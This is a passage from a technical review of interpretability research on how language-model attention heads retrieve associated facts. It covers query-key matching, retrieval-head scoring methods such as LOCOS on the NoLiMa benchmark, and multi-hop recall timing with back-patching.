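In one example, a model is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", or "No" if the colour is changed to red. Some heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attend from the colour word back to "banana" when the two fit. In these heads, yellow features in the query combine with banana features in the key to raise the attention score, while red features lower it. Discordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour doesn't fit, and the signs are reversed. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of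 this.

The researchers tested this by strengthening one red feature and weakening one yellow feature in these heads' queries, without changing the word "yellow" in the text. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

The matching account predicts yellow on one side and banana on the other. But a feature is a direction, and the direction labelled "banana" may overlap with the one for yellow, so the vector may already contain the colour even though the label doesn't mention it. The concordance heads' weights give some reason to suspect this, because the eigenvalues of M for these heads are mostly positive, which is typical of a head that gives high scores to vectors that resemble each other. Such a head would respond to "banana" only if something in the banana's vector already resembled yellow.

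The same heads also check sums, but with a different split between query and key. When the prompt asks whether 18+5=23, the query at "23" contains a feature for numbers five apart, and the head matches it with the "5" in the text. The model has worked out the difference on the query side, much as it would recall the opera house there in the question-time account. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the key side has a "correct answer" feature at 1945, and moving that feature to a wrong option changes the model's choice. The question comes first in that prompt, so the feature is more like a match flag than a recalled fact. Even within one model, the decisive step can therefore happen on the query side for some questions and on the key side for others.

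In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in the same model that responds to countries and cities. They wrote 185 sentences, each falsely stating that five cities are all in one country when one of them is elsewhere. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. To find out why, they compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They first subtracted the average country query from each query and the average city key from each key, so that only the differences between places counted.

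| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Residual stream: a country and its own cities | +0.17 |
| Head's query for a country and keys for its own cities | −0.47 |
| Head's query for a country and keys for cities elsewhere | +0.01 |

The country queries and city keys come from separate short sentences, so neither could have copied the link from the other. A weak association between a country and its cities must therefore exist before the head acts, and the head's weights make it much stronger and reverse its sign. This result falls between the reading-time and matching accounts. The resemblance of 0.17 might come from the model recalling the country at the city's name, from it recalling cities at the country's name, or from the words' input vectors alone. This head directs attention away from a country's own cities, whereas answering the Dresden question requires a head that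 directs attention to them.

Another example from Luger and colleagues is closer to the reading-time account. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. The strongest pair of features was Ivory Coast in the query and Zambia in the key. An earlier head had written the Zambia feature at "a" after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier token related to the country. So the model had linked an obscure name to Zambia while reading, and Zambia had become part of the key at a different token.

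When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. The median weight for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27, well above Zambia's but well below Ivory Coast's, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the original score. The test changed the query and left the Zambia feature in the key. If removing that feature changed the attention, that would be stronger evidence that the head uses it.

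Feature attribution explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the competing tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find out which competitors mattered. Their formula also needs adjusting for models with rotary position encoding, a common design that rotates queries and keys according to their positions in the text. In the multiple-choice example, the unexplained remainder hid how the "correct answer" feature arose. Examples can also mislead. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. Its feature pairs suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

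Studying one head at a time may also miss part of the computation. In a test of repetition, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of heads to change the model's prediction. They suspect so many were needed because later heads compensate for the altered ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides attention weights into components, ignoring the boundaries between heads, and finds that the components usually span several heads. If several heads share the link between Dresden and the opera house, each might show only a weak pairing.

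### Directions shared by queries and keys

Lee and colleagues need no autoencoder, but they have to choose the feature in advance. For each query q, they take one key k⁺ that matches it on the chosen feature and one key k⁻ that does not, keeping the other properties as similar as possible. They multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a matrix, and average these matrices over many examples:

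C⁺ = E[q k⁺ᵀ]

C⁻ = E[q k⁻ᵀ]

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever queries and keys have in common regardless of the feature, and leaves the contrastive covariance, ΔC. Singular value decomposition then splits ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, in order of strength. The feature's rank is the number of pairs needed to account for 99 per cent of ΔC's squared size. This is roughly the number of dimensions that the head uses to compare the feature.

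Lee and colleagues checked the method on single attention heads that they trained to find one of 16 items and report its label. Each item had two hidden properties, and a "selector" vector specified the properties of the item to find. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for both properties as long as the head had enough dimensions for them. Swapping the parts of two keys that encoded both properties moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the right number.

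This small experiment also shows that the method can't distinguish a match already present in the vectors from one created by the head's weights, because Lee and colleagues measure q and k after the weights have acted. The items and the selector encoded the same properties through different random matrices, so their vectors had no built-in resemblance. After training, their keys and queries still formed the same clusters. An alignment between a "Peru" query and a landmark's key could likewise come from the head's weights and not from a recalled country. Separating the two cases would require tracing the key directions back to the residual stream and checking what is there.

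They then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. For categories, they used 2,000 prompts with lists like those in the filter-head experiments and chose the three heads that attended most selectively to the requested items. In Llama, the contrastive covariance for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank 1, so the five together span at most five dimensions. On 1,000 test prompts, swapping only the components of two keys in these dimensions moved attention from one item to another, such as from a fruit to an animal, far more effectively than swapping five random dimensions.

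The keys therefore contain a category component that affects where these heads attend. But some attention stayed on the original item, so something else in the keys must also affect attention. That could be a resemblance between the category and particular items, or a second category signal that the method missed. The "countries" in this test were list items such as France, not the countries of landmarks, so the result doesn't show that landmark keys have a country component.

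Lee and colleagues also studied binding, which the Dresden question requires as well. Each of their 3,000 prompts describes nine objects in lettered boxes, such as "the jam is in box Z", and ends with a question about which box holds one of them. They analysed nine heads that attend to the right box. The key at each box letter encodes the object-box pair's position in the list, in two or three dimensions, and the object's identity, in nine or ten. To isolate the object's identity, they compared the keys at the same letter in two versions of a prompt, one with jam in the box and one with a pen. Swapping either component between two keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

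The key at "Z" thus contains the identity of an object mentioned before it. NoLiMa's inverted needles also put the landmark before the name, so a head could match the building directly at "Yuki" if the model handles the two kinds of sentence alike. But the box questions repeat the object's name, so they don't show that the key would also contain the building's city.

The order component complicates the question-time account. A query can contain "second pair" only if the model has already found the jam in the text and recorded its position, so earlier heads must have searched the passage first. Similarly, a query that contains the Semper Opera House may have got it from an earlier head that found the building in the passage. In that case, anyone who examined only the later head would wrongly conclude that the model had recalled the building from the question.

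Lee and colleagues also use these directions to account for part of each score. They divide the query into a part for order, a part for the object's identity and a remainder. Each part's dot product with a key is its contribution to the score. If the directions for order and identity overlap, the overlap counts towards whichever part the researchers remove first. In their example, order and identity leave some of the score unexplained. The same calculation for a Dresden question would need separate directions for the city and the building, and an experimenter would have to construct examples that vary one while keeping the other fixed.

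### Dividing a change in the score

Another approach compares two runs and asks how much of the change in a score comes from the key and how much from the query. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, use an exact formula for this. Let k⁰ and q⁰ be the key and query in the original run, k¹ and q¹ those in the altered run, and Δ the difference between the runs. Again leaving out the scaling by √d,

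Δs = k¹ · q¹ − k⁰ · q⁰ = Δk · q¹ + k⁰ · Δq

The first term is the key term and the second is the query term. The formula is exact, but it is not the only possible split. The key term includes Δk · Δq, the part of the change that occurs only when both vectors change, and this joint part could be counted in the query term instead. For example, suppose each vector has one entry, the key goes from 1 to 3, and the query goes from 2 to 5. The score rises from 2 to 15. Under this formula, the key accounts for 10 points of the increase and the query for 3. If the joint part, which is 6, were counted in the query term, the key would account for 4 and the query for 9. Which side contributed more may therefore depend on this choice, so it is safer to report the joint part separately.

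Zou and colleagues study injected concepts, not passage retrieval. They add a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of ten marked tokens, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model which position they altered, if any. In all three models they tested, removing the key term and the corresponding change in the values reduced accuracy more than removing the query term and the change in the attention weights. This result is weak evidence about where a model would link Dresden to the opera house. A large key term is unsurprising because the researchers made their change at the positions that supply the keys, and the key term also includes the joint part.

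They also compared concepts that the models located accurately with concepts that the models located poorly. In the heads that influence whether the model reports a change, the main component of the key change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the accurately located concepts, but the query's projection onto that component was 1.20 to 1.80 times larger. Accuracy was associated more with how well the query lined up with the change than with the size of the change. If this is also true of recalled facts, a city could be strongly present in a landmark's key and still contribute little to the score because the query points in another direction.

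Applying the formula to the Dresden question would require choosing the runs carefully. If the question comes after the passage, changing Dresden to Vienna in the question leaves the passage's keys the same, so the whole change in the score is in the query term under all three accounts. If the opera house is instead replaced with a building in Vienna, the key term will probably be large under all three accounts. In both cases, the split only shows where the two runs differ, so it can't identify where the association comes from.

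It is better to compare an ordinary run with one in which the experimenter blocks recall of the city at the passage's tokens. If the reading-time account is right, the score should fall, mainly because of a change in the key term. The query might change too, since the question's tokens can attend to the passage and may normally copy the city from it. Measuring the two terms separately would show how much each contributes to the fall.

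### Untrained keys and queries in NoLiMa

Only one of these approaches has been tested on NoLiMa's own texts. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the keys and queries of Nemotron-3-Nano, an open NVIDIA model, can pick out the relevant passage without any training for retrieval. It builds on *Retrieval from Within* (2026), which proposed that pretrained attention models already have this ability and studied it in models with separate networks for reading a text and generating an answer.

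Kinderman and colleagues divide the text into chunks. In each head, they average the keys over a chunk's tokens and the queries over the question's tokens, then take the dot product of the two averages. The mean over all H heads in a layer is the chunk's score:

sᵢ = (1/H) Σₕ q̄ₕ · k̄ᵢₕ

They rank the chunks by this score separately in each attention layer and measure recall, which is how often the evidence is among the n highest-ranked chunks. They report that these untrained representations do better than random selection. A text of 32,000 tokens contains about 230 chunks of 140 tokens, so ten chunks chosen at random would include the right one about 4 per cent of the time.

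Averaging makes this a crude measure of what attention can do. The dot product of the two averages equals the average score over every pair of a question token and a chunk token. With 12 tokens in the question and 140 in the chunk, that is 1,680 pairs, and only a few of them link "Dresden" to the opera house. Averaging over heads dilutes the link further if only a few heads make it. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the model's attention layers do not use rotary position encoding, so the averages at least don't mix vectors rotated by different amounts.

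NoLiMa's questions share few words with their needles, so literal repetition is unlikely to explain the whole result. The result suggests that attention in the ordinary model can use the association that links a question to its needle. But random selection is a weak control, because a question about a character might match the needle just because the needle is about a named person. A stronger control would replace the opera house with a building in another city and check whether the chunk's rank falls.

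The ranking would not show whether the query or the key supplied the association, because recall depends only on the total score, which could be high on any of the three accounts. Measuring recall in each layer could show where a match becomes possible, but not which side is responsible, because the query and the key both change from layer to layer.

The full UNREAL system, which involves training, slightly narrows down where the link could be made. It adds fewer than 500,000 trained parameters to the unchanged model and gives the model only the chunks it selects. At 128,000 tokens, this raises Nemotron-3-Nano's accuracy on NoLiMa from 1.0 to 24.83 per cent. The system encodes each chunk without the question and compares internal vectors directly, without query and key matrices. The link must therefore already be in the vectors, because the final match can't come from a pairing stored in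 such matrices. It could still come from either the chunk or the question, and training may have taught the system to recall things when processing the question that the original model would not.

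## Attention heads that write the answer

To answer the Dresden question, the model has to find the opera house and also write "Yuki". Some methods for identifying the heads that write the name measure where a head attends, and others measure what it adds to the answer. A head can be essential for writing the name even if other parts of the network linked the opera house to Dresden.

### Heads that copy

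Wenhao Wu and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied pre-caching, identified what they called retrieval heads by looking for copying. They used the literal needle-in-a-haystack test, where the model can copy its answer from the needle. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, describe the criterion as two conditions. The token that receives the head's highest attention weight must lie in the needle, and it must be the same token that the model generates next. A head's retrieval score is then

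score(h) = |g_h ∩ a| / |a|

where a is the set of tokens in the needle's answer and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied. A head that copies seven of ten answer tokens scores 0.7. Every head above a chosen threshold counts as a retrieval head, as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains.

The resulting list averages over many steps. Lin and colleagues applied the same criterion to each generated token separately, using random strings as needles. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. When they masked the heads that were copying at each step, some of the usual retrieval heads began to copy in their place, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they had masked 20 heads.

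This criterion works poorly for the Dresden question. If a head attends mainly to "Opera House" while the model generates "Yuki", the head gets no credit, even if it supplied the name. Gema and colleagues found that the best head's score fell from 0.97 on the literal test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the fall to the criterion, not to a change in how the model retrieves information. Since the name is in the needle, a head could still meet the criterion by attending to "Yuki". The low score suggests that heads rarely do, although the score would also be low if their highest attention weight usually went to an attention sink.

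### Attention from the question's tokens

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying requirement. They measure how much attention the question's tokens pay to the relevant document:

QRscore(h) = (1/|q|) Σₜ Σⱼ A_h(t → j)

Here t runs over the |q| tokens of the question, j runs over the tokens of the relevant document, and A_h(t → j) is the attention weight from t to j. The method needs a label for the relevant document but not the answer.

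Zhang and colleagues selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B using 70 questions about long chat histories. Masking the top 32 of these heads made the model fail the literal needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though the researchers had chosen those heads using the literal test. Only 8 heads were on both lists.

The new score uses attention from the question, before the model has generated any of the answer, so high scores mean that some heads are already attending to the relevant passage. Finding the passage doesn't guarantee a good answer. In a test of claims about books, Zhang and colleagues ranked chapters by the attention of the selected heads. The five highest-ranked chapters included 94.6 per cent of the relevant ones for Llama 3.2 3B and 98.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. When each model then judged the claims using only its five chapters,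 the 3B model scored 24.4 and the 70B model scored 74.1.

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, tested copying without requiring the model to search for the text. They hid the titles of famous poems in short biographies and increased the attention of 40 retrieval heads to those titles. Llama 3.1 8B then reproduced the titles with a recall of 93 per cent, compared with 16 per cent when they did the same to random heads. Once these heads attend to the right tokens, their value and output weights can copy them, regardless of what caused the attention.

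### Scoring what a head writes

Gema and colleagues' method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), measures how much a head's output directly raises the logit of the correct answer. Suppose the model is about to generate "Yuki". The contribution of the token at position j through one head is

φⱼ = αⱼ (u · W_O vⱼ)

where αⱼ, vⱼ and W_O are the attention weight, value and output weights, as before. The vector u is the row of the model's final matrix that converts the residual stream into a logit for "Yuki". A head gets a high φⱼ only if it attends to the token and what it writes from there points towards "Yuki".

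Some heads might raise the logit for "Yuki" wherever they attend, for instance because they favour names in general. To discount these, LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has n tokens and the whole text has N, the two quantities are

Φ⁺ = Σ φⱼ over the needle

Φ⁻ = n/(N − n) × Σ φⱼ over all other positions

The factor n/(N − n) scales the other positions' contribution down to that of a stretch as long as the needle. A head's LOCOS score is the average of Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ over the answer tokens in tests that the model passes.

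Gema and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000. The needle mentions Kiasma, a museum in Helsinki. A head gives the token "Kiasma" a weight of only 0.08, but that token adds 1.3 to the logit for "Yuki". All 12 needle tokens together add 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, which scales down to 0.23 for 12 tokens, so the contrast is about 4.5. Without the scaling, the head would seem to get most of its support for "Yuki" from irrelevant text.

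As a control, Gema and colleagues replace φⱼ in LOCOS with the attention weight αⱼ. The control still contrasts the needle with the rest of the text, but it ignores what the head writes. LOCOS would reduce to this comparison of attention weights if a head's output pointed towards the answer equally strongly from every position.

LOCOS can also miss heads that matter for the bridging association, because it measures only a head's direct effect on the answer's logit. A head that finds the opera house and passes its identity to a later head may get a low score, even though the search depends on it. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the score misses effects that arise only after later attention heads or MLPs transform a head's output.

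### What happens without these heads

Gema and colleagues scored heads in six models, using one-hop NoLiMa questions in texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They then ablated the top heads and tested each model on 800 other prompts. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, which they define as the length of the longest sequence of words shared with the correct answer, in order, divided by the length of that answer. When the answer is a one-word name, the score is 1 if the name appears and 0 if it doesn't, so Qwen3-8B's initial score of 0.401 means that it named the right character in about 40 per cent of the tests. The table shows its score after they ablated 50 heads.

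| How the researchers chose the heads | ROUGE-L in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention only, needle compared with other positions | 0.148 |
| Copying on the literal needle test | 0.292 |
| Copying on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The attention-only control reproduces about half of LOCOS's advantage over the copying heads, so that half comes from dropping the copying requirement and comparing positions. In this model, the rest comes from measuring what the heads write.

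LOCOS has a less consistent advantage in other models. In Qwen3-32B, ablating 50 heads chosen by LOCOS left a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for the attention-only control. The two methods performed similarly in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only control found more important heads than LOCOS when larger numbers of heads were ablated. Ablating its top 20 left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS, and ablating its top 50 also lowered the score more.

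The Gemma result could mean that heads which find the needle but don't write the name matter more in that model. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for indirect effects with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that estimates how later layers will transform a vector. The correction closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but it was worse at selecting the very top heads. They conclude that, in this model, where a head attends predicts its importance better than any of their linear measures of what it writes.

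Testing LOCOS heads by removing them also risks circularity. LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct name, so removing them might lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. As a check, Gema and colleagues ablated heads with the most negative scores, meaning heads that support the name mainly from outside the needle. Together these heads contributed just as much, but removing them left NoLiMa scores close to normal. This is good evidence that reading from the needle matters. However, the ablation makes a head's attention nearly uniform, so it may hardly change a head that already spreads its attention over the whole text.

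LOCOS heads also matter for other tasks. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 of them reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on two BABILong tasks about tracking objects through a story. In the Gemma and OLMo models, ablating heads chosen for literal copying reduced MuSiQue accuracy more than ablating LOCOS heads did.

### Literal questions depend on many of the same heads

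Gema and colleagues ablated the same heads and ran the literal needle test. Performance fell in five of the six models, which suggests that the heads do more than bridge different wordings. In all six models, performance fell faster on NoLiMa than on the literal test.

The damage to literal retrieval suggests that many LOCOS heads do something both tasks require, such as reading an answer from the passage and writing it to the output. Gema and colleagues propose that the drop is larger on NoLiMa because the list also includes heads whose output points towards the answer only in non-literal retrieval. The drop could also be larger because NoLiMa is harder. A literal match probably produces a higher attention score, so the remaining heads may still find the needle after an ablation that makes a looser match fail.

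The two tests also use different needles and answers. A better comparison would use NoLiMa's direct questions, which name the opera house and leave the needle unchanged. If the ablation harmed the Dresden question much more than the direct one, even from the same starting accuracy, it would be more likely that the heads help link Dresden to the opera house.

### A different list from patching

Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching in two models. They copied one head's output at a time from a normal run into a run with the needle removed or scrambled, and measured how much the correct name's logit rose relative to the logit of its strongest competitor. Unlike LOCOS, this measure includes effects that pass through later layers.

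The top-ten lists of heads from patching and LOCOS shared only 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so two random lists of ten would share fewer than 0.1 heads on average. The overlap is well above chance, but the lists are mostly different.

One reason is that patching tests each head alone. If several heads can supply the same name, restoring any one of them may have little effect, even though removing them all at once severely harms performance. Conversely, patching can detect a head that helps a later head find the name, which LOCOS would miss. Gema and colleagues therefore claim only that their top heads matter as a group. The group ablation supports that claim, but it can't show which heads find the passage, which write the name, and which do both.

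### How a head reads "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki"

When a head attends to the landmark but writes the name, as in Gema and colleagues' illustration, the landmark's vector may already contain the name. This is a simpler explanation than the head inferring the answer from the landmark's meaning.

When a landmark follows the name, as in NoLiMa's default word order, the landmark's residual stream can pick up information about the name as the model processes the sentence. A later head then computes a value from that residual stream, and the head's output weights write the part of the value that encodes "Yuki".

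The benchmark assigns names to landmarks arbitrarily, so the pairing must come from the text. The model could not have learned in training that the Eiffel Tower goes with Yuki, since another version of the same prompt pairs it with a different person. In contrast, a head's value and output weights can store facts such as who owns Beats Music. Gema and colleagues also mention heads that could attend to "Paris" and write "France". Such a head would supply the fact from its weights, but one that writes "Yuki" from the landmark only has to pass on a name it received.

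The name therefore probably reaches the landmark at reading time, but this is not evidence for the reading-time account of the bridging association, the link between the landmark and its city. The model could store "Yuki" at "Eiffel Tower" without recalling Paris there, and then recall the tower when it processes a question about Paris. It could also recall Paris at the landmark but fail to transfer the name. The name has to be in the value that the head copies, while on the reading-time account the city has to be in the key that attracts the head's attention.

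Gema and colleagues didn't test how the name gets to the landmark. An experimenter could do so by blocking attention from the landmark's tokens to "Yuki" while the model reads the needle. If a head still attended to the landmark when the question was about Paris but stopped writing "Yuki", the transfer of the name would be separate from the association that guides the search. The model might still answer correctly by getting the name another way, so the experimenter would need to measure the head's attention and output as well as the model's accuracy.

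### What the ablation shows about queries

LOCOS selects heads by what they write, but the ablation stops them from choosing where to read. It replaces each head's query with an average query from 50 other NoLiMa prompts. This average doesn't depend on the current question, so attention becomes roughly uniform. In a 3,000-token text, a 12-token needle would receive about 0.4 per cent of the attention weight, too little for the head to pick out the name.

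The paper's descriptions of the ablation differ on which positions it affects, and this matters for interpreting the result. The main text describes replacing the query at every step of generating the answer, and the appendix on implementation describes setting the queries to zero at those steps. The appendix on the experimental setup instead describes inserting the average query at every token position.

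If the replacement happens only during generation, the vectors for the passage and the earlier part of the question remain normal, so the result shows that producing the answer depends on the selected heads' queries at that stage. If it happens at every position, the ablation also disrupts what these heads do while the model processes the needle, which could include transferring "Yuki" to the landmark or otherwise preparing the passage for later layers.

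Such disruption at the passage is unlikely to explain the whole effect in Qwen3-8B. The ten highest-scoring groups of heads (each group shares its keys and values) are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36, so anything they change at the passage can reach the answer only through the few layers above them. More plausibly, the model needs question-dependent queries to select the right information at the end.

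A query can be necessary without containing the bridging association. All three accounts require a query that depends on the question, so replacing the query would make the search fail whichever account is right. Replacing it would also disrupt the search for a direct question that names the opera house.

These heads are late enough that an earlier head may already have found the opera house by layer 29, leaving the late head only to retrieve the name. In Llama 3.3 70B, the filter heads that select items from a list are mostly in the middle layers, which would fit this division of work. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differ.

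Kahardipraja and colleagues found a similar sequence within Llama 3.1 8B. They traced the model's output back through the network to measure how much each head's attention to the question and to the answer in the text contributed to it. The question's contribution peaked in the middle layers and the answer's peaked later. They also took the outputs of 40 heads that process the question and inserted them into a prompt that contained only a biography. The model answered the missing question with a recall of 95 per cent, compared with 18 per cent when the outputs came from random heads. Information about what the user is asking is therefore available before the later heads retrieve the answer, though the experiment didn't test whether that information includes recalled landmarks.

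### Where the knowledge about cities comes from

To check whether the LOCOS heads are necessary for every kind of answer, Gema and colleagues tested the ablated models without a passage, asking which country a city belongs to, popular facts and simple arithmetic. Performance on these questions stayed close to normal, while NoLiMa scores collapsed. In all six models, the gap between the two losses, each measured as a share of the original score, was larger for LOCOS than for any other selection method.

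The models can therefore recall a city's country without the queries of these heads, which suggests that MLPs or other heads supply such knowledge. This fits both the reading-time and question-time accounts, since both require earlier layers to recall the association. But the control questions were about cities and their countries, while the one-hop Dresden question requires a link between a landmark and its city. Asking the ablated model which city contains the Semper Opera House would be a closer test.

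Even if the model still answered "Which city is the Semper Opera House in?" correctly with the head ablated, the matching account would remain possible, because the model may store the fact in more than one place. The head's query and key weights could pair Dresden with the opera house during a search, while MLPs separately store the fact for answering the question directly. Ablating the head would then stop the search but leave the direct answer intact.

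Kahardipraja and colleagues looked for "parametric heads", which contribute stored knowledge. They compared each head's contribution when a model answered from memory with its contribution when the model followed a passage containing a false answer. Removing the parametric heads reduced performance on questions without a passage but had little effect when a passage supplied the answer. Removing the heads that process the context also harmed answers from memory, probably because some of them help the model understand the question.

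They then took the outputs of 50 parametric heads from a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. In Llama 3.1 8B, the answer matched the first person's attribute 39 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for random heads. These outputs can carry facts about a person from one prompt to another, but the experiment doesn't show whether the heads retrieved the facts themselves or passed on what earlier layers had recalled.

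A few parametric heads are in early layers, just before the question's contribution begins to rise. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that these heads enrich the question with stored knowledge. If they do the same for the Dresden question, the query could contain some of the city's landmarks by the time later heads search the passage. The suggestion is based on where the heads are in the network, and the experiments didn't test questions that need a bridging association to find the passage.

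## Two-hop questions and the layer at which the first hop finishes

To link the opera house to a question about Saxony, a model may have to recall the city and then the state, and it may recall the state in too late a layer for the head that searches the text to use it. The idea that late recall causes such failures comes from research on questions without a passage. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from "Imagine" to John Lennon, and the second leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the model needs but appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

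### Where each hop appears

Biran and colleagues generated 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed questions that it could answer by a shortcut. If a model gives Yoko Ono after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", it may answer the whole question without identifying Lennon. They then formed two groups. In one, the model answered both the first hop and the whole question correctly. In the other, it answered each hop correctly on its own but failed the whole question, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure. The groups contained between 172 and 656 questions for each of six models.

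The researchers used Patchscopes, a method in which the model describes a vector in words, to see what the vector contains. They copied the vector at "Imagine" after a given layer and inserted it at a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation"). If the model continued with John Lennon, they concluded that the vector encoded him. An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), projected the vector onto the model's vocabulary and looked for the first token of the bridge entity's name. Patchscopes can reveal an entity in early layers where that projection doesn't. It is also a more lenient test, because the researchers tried every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time, and because the model could do part of the recall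 while processing the second prompt.

The bridge entity was readable at the last token of the song's name in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model and group. The answer was readable at the last token of the prompt in 71 to 86 per cent of the questions the model got right and 33 to 65 per cent of those it got wrong. The table shows the average layer at which each first became readable, with correctly answered questions before the slash and failed ones after it.

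| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears before the answer. Biran and colleagues infer that early layers resolve the first hop at the song's name, middle layers carry the result to the end of the prompt, and later layers resolve the second hop there. They attribute the failures to the first hop sometimes finishing too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second.

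Comparing correct and failed questions only partly supports this. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appears 0.2 to 3 layers later in failed questions than in correct ones, but in the other two it appears slightly earlier. The averages also leave out questions where Patchscopes never found the bridge entity.

A second comparison concerns when information moves from the song's name to the last token. In five of the six models, the researchers detected this transfer earlier in failed questions than in correct ones. In Llama 3 8B, they detected it on average at layer 7.5 for failed questions, before Lennon became readable at layer 11.9. For correct questions, Lennon became readable at layer 8.9, before the transfer at layer 10.2. These results are not clear evidence of bad timing, because the researchers used a different standard for each group. When they blocked attention between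 the two tokens, they counted any change in the text for failed questions, but for correct questions they counted only changes that made the answer wrong. The looser standard could make the transfer seem earlier in failed questions.

### Feeding a late vector into an early layer

If the later layers lack the fact but the earlier ones have it, returning the late result to the earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching:

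1. Run the prompt and save the vector at one token after a later layer, say layer 15.
2. Run the same prompt again and, at an earlier layer, say layer 5, replace the vector at that token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

Layers 6 to 15 now process the token a second time. If Lennon first became readable at layer 12, he is now available from layer 5, so the model has more layers left in which to recall his wife. The procedure requires no training and adds nothing to the text.

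Back-patching the song's last token produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model. Back-patching the last token of the prompt did so for 36 to 62 per cent.

These figures count a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the chances were independent, about 39 per cent of questions would have at least one lucky pair. Neighbouring pairs have similar effects, so the true rate would be lower, but the calculation shows how much trying every pair can raise the figures. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

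When back-patching at the last token corrects a failed question, the reason is also ambiguous. The answer could already be read at that token in a third to two thirds of failed questions, so back-patching may sometimes strengthen an answer that the model had computed but did not output.

### Back-patching with fixed layers

*Too Late to Recall* tests the timing explanation on questions about pictures, where the first hop is to recognise what the picture shows. The researchers used only pictures whose subject the model could identify, and asked for a fact about that subject. LLaVA-MORE-8B answered 23 per cent of these questions correctly, while the language model it was built on answered 41 per cent correctly when given the subject's name in text. Gemma-3-12B scored 40 per cent with both pictures and names. Probes could identify the pictured object in Gemma's early layers, but not until the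 middle-to-late layers of the LLaVA models. The models that recognised objects late were therefore also the ones that answered fewer questions correctly from pictures than from names.

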